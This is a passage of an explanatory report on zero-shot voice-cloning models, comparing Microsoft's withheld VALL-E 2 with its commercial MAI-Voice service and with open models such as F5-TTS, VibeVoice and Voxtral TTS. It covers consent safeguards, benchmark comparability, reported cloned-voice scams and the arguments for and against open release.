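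When the VALL-E 2 paper appeared, Microsoft was already offering voice cloning to businesses through personal voice, a service on its Azure cloud platform. By April 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* set rules for customers who offered the feature to their own users. These customers had to collect legally sufficient consent, let people withdraw their voices at any time and make users record scripts inside the application. They also had to block pre-existing recordings, the kind an impostor is most likely to have.

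According to Microsoft, only eligible customers with an approved use can build the service into their software, and the speaker must record a verbal statement. In Microsoft's sample wording, speakers state their full name and the company's name, and acknowledge that the company will use their recordings to make a synthetic version of their voice. Under its eligibility rules, as archived in July 2025, Microsoft limits such services to customers it manages directly and rejects applications from personal email addresses. One approved use is dubbing films and television, if the customer keeps sole control of the voice model and its output.

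Microsoft also watermarks the speech, and the watermark identifies which voice the customer used. Eligible customers can request the software that reads it. The watermark can be used to trace audio from Microsoft's service, but it does little to help people who receive a suspicious call, and it cannot reveal a clone made with someone else's model.

Personal voice therefore had a consent procedure and a way to recognise its output, which roughly match the two conditions in the VALL-E 2 paper. This makes "too dangerous to release" harder to accept as a complete explanation. Microsoft could have offered the model to approved customers through this existing restricted service, but it announced no plans to do so. It may have considered even that too risky, or it may have had no commercial need for a research model trained on English audiobooks.

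Microsoft has since put more capable models into the service. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*, the first model in its MAI-Voice series could clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, with no further training. Its successor is closer to VALL-E 2. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, published on 2 June 2026, announced zero-shot cloning from 5 to 60 seconds of audio in 15 languages. In listening tests across 11 languages, 45.5% of responses favoured the model's speech, 44% favoured real recordings and the rest were ties. This nearly even result is similar to VALL-E 2's naturalness score on LibriSpeech, but MAI-Voice-2 achieved it across many languages and is on sale.

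Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the price as $22 per million characters of text. To clone a voice, customers must apply for access and then upload the speaker's recorded consent. Microsoft AI claims that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", but this is true only if its vetting and consent checks never fail. On 1 October 2026, the company launched MAI-Voice-2.1 and a faster version, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. Li Dan's *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that both can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio and have consent safeguards.

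Microsoft has not documented any link between these models and VALL-E, and neither the MAI-Voice-2 announcement nor its model card mentions the earlier research. The model card's list of uses closely resembles the one in the VALL-E 2 statement, including the unusual phrase "self-authored content", but this may only mean that both teams drew on the same company guidelines. Microsoft's statement that it had no plans for a release applied only to VALL-E 2, and by 2026 approved customers could buy the same kind of voice cloning from the company under another name.

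## Open voice models and the VibeVoice withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

While Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 private, other developers were releasing open voice models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In June 2024 these models were clearly worse than VALL-E 2, but by October at least one had roughly matched it on the standard audiobook test. In August 2025 Microsoft released an open model of its own, VibeVoice, which could imitate voices from samples. It disabled the project eleven days later because of misuse.

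### Open models before and after VALL-E 2

In spring 2024, anyone who wanted to clone a voice on their own computer could choose among XTTS v2, OpenVoice and VoiceCraft, but each had an obvious weakness. *SD-Eval* (2024), a paper on spoken dialogue, lists VoiceCraft with a word error rate of 6.68 and a speaker similarity of 0.45 on LibriSpeech, slightly worse than Microsoft's 2023 figures for the first VALL-E. OpenVoice made the fewest word errors of the five models in *Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024), but its output resembled the speaker least. XTTS v2 scored a full point below real speech for similarity in VoiceCraft's listening test. Releasing VALL-E 2 would therefore have given users of open models, including fraudsters, a better tool than they had.

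That changed within months. *F5-TTS* (October 2024) introduced an open model of the same name and compared it with VALL-E 2 and two recent open models, CosyVoice and MaskGCT. The table below takes its figures for the three open models from that paper. VALL-E 2's figures come from *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (2024), in which some of the same Microsoft researchers scored its audio again. VoiceCraft's come from *SD-Eval*, and those for the two 2026 models come from *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* and *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026). The tests differ, so the table also gives the score for real speech on the same test where available.

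| Model | Date of paper | Public can clone voices with it | Test | WER (real speech) | SIM (real speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | March 2024 | Yes | LibriSpeech | 6.68 | 0.45 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | No | LibriSpeech | 2.44 (2.15) | 0.643 (0.779) |
| CosyVoice | July 2024 | Yes | LibriSpeech-PC | 3.59 (2.23) | 0.66 (0.69) |
| MaskGCT | September 2024 | Yes | LibriSpeech, 40 samples | 2.63 (1.94) | 0.687 (0.68) |
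| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Yes | LibriSpeech-PC | 2.42 (2.23) | 0.66 (0.69) |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | Yes | SEED-TTS, English | 1.24 | not given |
| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | No, preset voices only | SEED-TTS, English | 1.23 | 0.628 |

F5-TTS is the closest match to VALL-E 2. The F5-TTS researchers also scored their model with the speech recogniser that produced VALL-E 2's figure of 2.44. By that measure, F5-TTS's word error rate was 0.20 points above that of real speech, and VALL-E 2's was 0.29 points above. The test clips were not identical, so the two models are tied at best, but F5-TTS came only four months after Microsoft's paper.

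The evidence for the open model was stronger in one respect, because its developers ran a listening test on English recordings from Common Voice, a collection of clips recorded by volunteers. Listeners preferred F5-TTS to the real recordings by 0.31 points for naturalness and rated its similarity at 3.89, against 3.91 for real speech. Its WER was 1.83, against 2.06 for real speech. F5-TTS fell short of the VALL-E 2 paper's definition of human parity by 0.02 points on similarity.

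It also took little computing power to train and run. The team trained it for just over a week on eight Nvidia A100 processors, using about 95,000 hours of public English and Chinese speech. At its faster setting, it produced ten seconds of speech in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gamers. Microsoft researchers who rescored VALL-E 2 reported that it needed 7.3 seconds to produce the same length, though they may have used different hardware.

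Later open models did well even on VCTK, the dataset with varied accents where VALL-E 2 had fallen short of parity. *RVCBench* (2026), a voice cloning benchmark, reports a SIM of 0.69 for Qwen3-TTS and 0.58 for both F5-TTS and Fish Audio S2 on clean VCTK recordings. VALL-E 2's best single-attempt score on VCTK was 0.558, with ten-second prompts. With background noise, the benchmark scores fell to 0.57 for Qwen3-TTS and 0.48 for Fish Audio S2.

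### Why scores from different papers do not line up

The first VALL-E had a word error rate of 5.9% on LibriSpeech in Microsoft's 2023 paper and 3.1% in its 2024 paper. Between the two papers, Microsoft changed the training data, the speech recogniser and the speaker prompt, which went from a random three-second clip to a whole utterance of four to ten seconds. The two figures do not show how much each change contributed to the difference.

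The choice of recogniser alone can make a large difference to the word error rate (WER). *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* reports WERs of 1.5 and 2.44 for the same VALL-E 2 audio, run through two recognisers. Real speech scored 1.61 and 2.15 respectively. VALL-E 2 therefore beat real speech only with the first recogniser, which makes the WER part of Microsoft's parity claim look fragile.

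The same paper describes a second listening test on 40 LibriSpeech samples. VALL-E 2 scored 0.085 below real speech for naturalness, and 3.88 for similarity against 3.94 for real speech. It had been ahead on both measures in Microsoft's first test. Both new differences are small, and the one for similarity is well within the margin of error, so they do not show that VALL-E 2 was worse than real speech, but they suggest that its earlier lead depended on the test. One known difference between the tests is that listeners in the second heard the real recordings at their original 16 kHz sampling rate, whereas the VALL-E 2 team had used versions converted to 24 kHz.

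Similarity scores have the same problem. VALL-E 2 scored higher than MELLE, a newer Microsoft model, on one speaker-verification model (0.643 to 0.625) and lower on another (0.662 to 0.680). Scores also depend on the reference recording. Microsoft's 2023 paper compared VALL-E's speech with a version of the prompt that the codec had compressed and rebuilt, while the 2024 paper used the original prompt. *SD-Eval* puts the two kinds of score in separate columns, but many comparisons do not. Voxtral TTS's 0.628 comes from another setup, so it is weak evidence of whether that model is better or worse than VALL-E 2.

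The name "VALL-E" can be misleading in published comparisons. *CosyVoice* (2024) lists "VALL-E" with a WER of 18.7, and *Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* gives it 10.1. Microsoft never released VALL-E, so these figures presumably describe independent rebuilds, which were often much weaker. *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) is more careful and separates three versions of VALL-E by training data, including one it reproduced from open code.

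Results also depend heavily on the test material. Qwen3-TTS's WER of 1.24 is for the SEED-TTS test. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) tested the official versions of several open models with the recommended settings, and reports a WER for Qwen3-TTS of 3.38 on one set of recordings and 79.14 on another. F5-TTS ranged from 2.17 to 136.03. A WER can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors. A model that does well on clean, short sentences can fail badly on harder material, and nobody outside Microsoft could run VALL-E 2 on such tests.

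### VibeVoice, August to September 2025

Microsoft released VibeVoice's text-to-speech model openly on 25 August 2025, fourteen months after the VALL-E 2 paper. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Users supply a script and a voice sample for each speaker, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*. VibeVoice can generate such long recordings because it uses 7.5 frames for each second of speech, a tenth of the rate in VALL-E 2's codec. A language model follows the dialogue, and a second network adds the acoustic detail. In Microsoft's tests, 24 listeners rated its speech above that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ElevenLabs' v3.

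Microsoft intended VibeVoice for research only, and the software added a spoken notice and a hidden watermark to each recording. The terms of use prohibited impersonation, disinformation and real-time deepfakes, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*. The notice and watermark partly met the VALL-E 2 researchers' request for a way to detect synthetic speech. Neither outlet mentions any check that the speaker had agreed, which was the researchers' other condition. Such safeguards are also hard to enforce in open software because users can change the code.

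On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice is still on the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft originally said that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a very demanding condition for software that runs on other people's computers. It later replaced this sentence with a statement that it had removed the text-to-speech code, and no longer mentioned a condition for bringing it back.

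Neither version of the notice describes the misuse, and Microsoft did not say how many cases it had found or whether anyone was harmed. The misuse could therefore have been fraud, unauthorised imitation of celebrities or something milder.

People who had downloaded the model before its removal could keep it and share it. A commenter in *Microsoft VibeVoice*, a Hacker News thread from April 2026, noted that the original model was still available elsewhere.

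### Open weights without open cloning

Microsoft limited the choice of voices in its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025. The model is smaller than its predecessor and starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Users choose from voices that Microsoft has already converted into the form the model needs, and anyone who wants a different voice has to contact the team. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start sooner. Later in December, it added experimental voices in nine more languages.

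The French company Mistral AI did something similar with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. According to the paper, the model can clone a voice from three seconds of audio and its weights are public. However, users cannot clone voices with the published files because Mistral left out the encoder, the component that turns a recording into codes for the model. Trying to supply a recording produces an error message, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the developers of software for running AI models.

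Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the model's information page, lists 20 preset voices and directs users who want others to the company's own platform. The page does not present this as a safety measure, and Mistral had a commercial reason to keep voice cloning for its platform, since cloning was where it had the larger lead over ElevenLabs. Listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to an ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time when both cloned voices, but only 58.3% of the time when both used their standard voices. Commercial access costs $0.016 per 1,000 characters, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. The public weights are for non-commercial use only, a restriction that Mistral says it inherited from the licences of the preset voices.

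In both releases, the developers published a speech model but withheld something needed to imitate a new person. Microsoft could have considered doing the same with VALL-E 2, but the design would have made it difficult. The model encodes speaker prompts with EnCodec, which was already public, so Microsoft had no private encoder to withhold.

### Evidence of harm

Scammers do use cloned voices, but it is hard to trace the fraud to a particular model. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported a case from Florida in October 2026. According to the police, scammers cloned a law-enforcement officer's voice, left a voicemail for a resident and used the officer's picture to make the call more convincing. It was one of a series of scams in which callers claim the victim has missed jury duty or faces arrest. Similar reports from Georgia and Pennsylvania did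 not explicitly mention AI.

Cole also describes a much more expensive case from February 2026, in which a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers imitated the managing partner of a law firm. The article does not identify the software used in either case. It says scammers have used commercially available tools for years, so even a complete ban on open models would have left them other options.

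The reports do not name the tool used, so these cases cannot show whether open release increased fraud or whether withholding VALL-E 2 prevented any. The Florida account also includes no technical evidence that the voice was synthetic.

### The case for and against withholding

OpenAI and Feiteng Li both held back voice models to avoid misuse. Neither could prevent others from building similar ones, but withholding a model can still help if people use the delay to prepare, for instance by phasing out voice checks at banks, as OpenAI urged. If F5-TTS is a fair substitute for VALL-E 2, Microsoft kept this level of English voice cloning out of public hands for only about four months.

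Withholding a model also lets its developer change the decision later. Microsoft can still release VALL-E 2 or add safeguards to it, but it cannot take back every copy of VibeVoice, whose weights it published. This is the clearest advantage of not releasing a model, and it holds however dangerous the model turns out to be. A developer that is unsure about the risk can wait and learn more.

The developers of F5-TTS had very similar concerns to Microsoft's, but they promised to release their code and models to improve transparency and make research reproducible. Their ethics statement opens by calling the work "purely a research project", as Microsoft's does, and names the spoofing of voice identification as a risk. They wrote that "it should be imperative to implement watermarks" and develop a detector, but did not report building either. The *Voxtral TTS* researchers also gave further research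 as a reason for publishing weights. Open weights have a practical benefit for businesses too, which may want to own their voice models and run them locally, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases open weights speaking AI model Voxtral TTS* (2026) suggested. vLLM's guide makes running them locally possible.

The argument that releasing models helps research has some force. The F5-TTS team complained that earlier researchers had not released their lists of speaker prompts, which made fair comparison difficult, and published a test set of 1,127 samples to help. Safety researchers also need access to models. *Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a collection of fake speech made with five voice-cloning models so that others could develop detectors. The rebuilt version of VALL-E produced the fewest usable clips because it was relatively unstable. A detector trained on a weak rebuild may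 not recognise speech from the original model.

Microsoft could have met part of this need without releasing VALL-E 2. The team gave audio files to the researchers who later rescored the model, and those files were enough to test its accuracy with a second recogniser and a second group of listeners. Microsoft could have offered a larger collection of clips to people working on detection. Outsiders still could not have tested new voices or harder sentences, but sharing clips would have carried much less risk than publishing the weights.

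*VALL-E 2* names people who have lost their speech as possible beneficiaries. They need a working tool, not an audio archive. The tool does not necessarily have to be open, since OpenAI had already helped one such patient through limited access to Voice Engine.

Open substitutes weaken the arguments both for and against withholding VALL-E 2. Once people could download F5-TTS, keeping VALL-E 2 private did little to stop a competent fraudster, but it also deprived researchers and patients of less. The remaining differences were in convenience and quality, and by 2026 even those probably favoured the open models.
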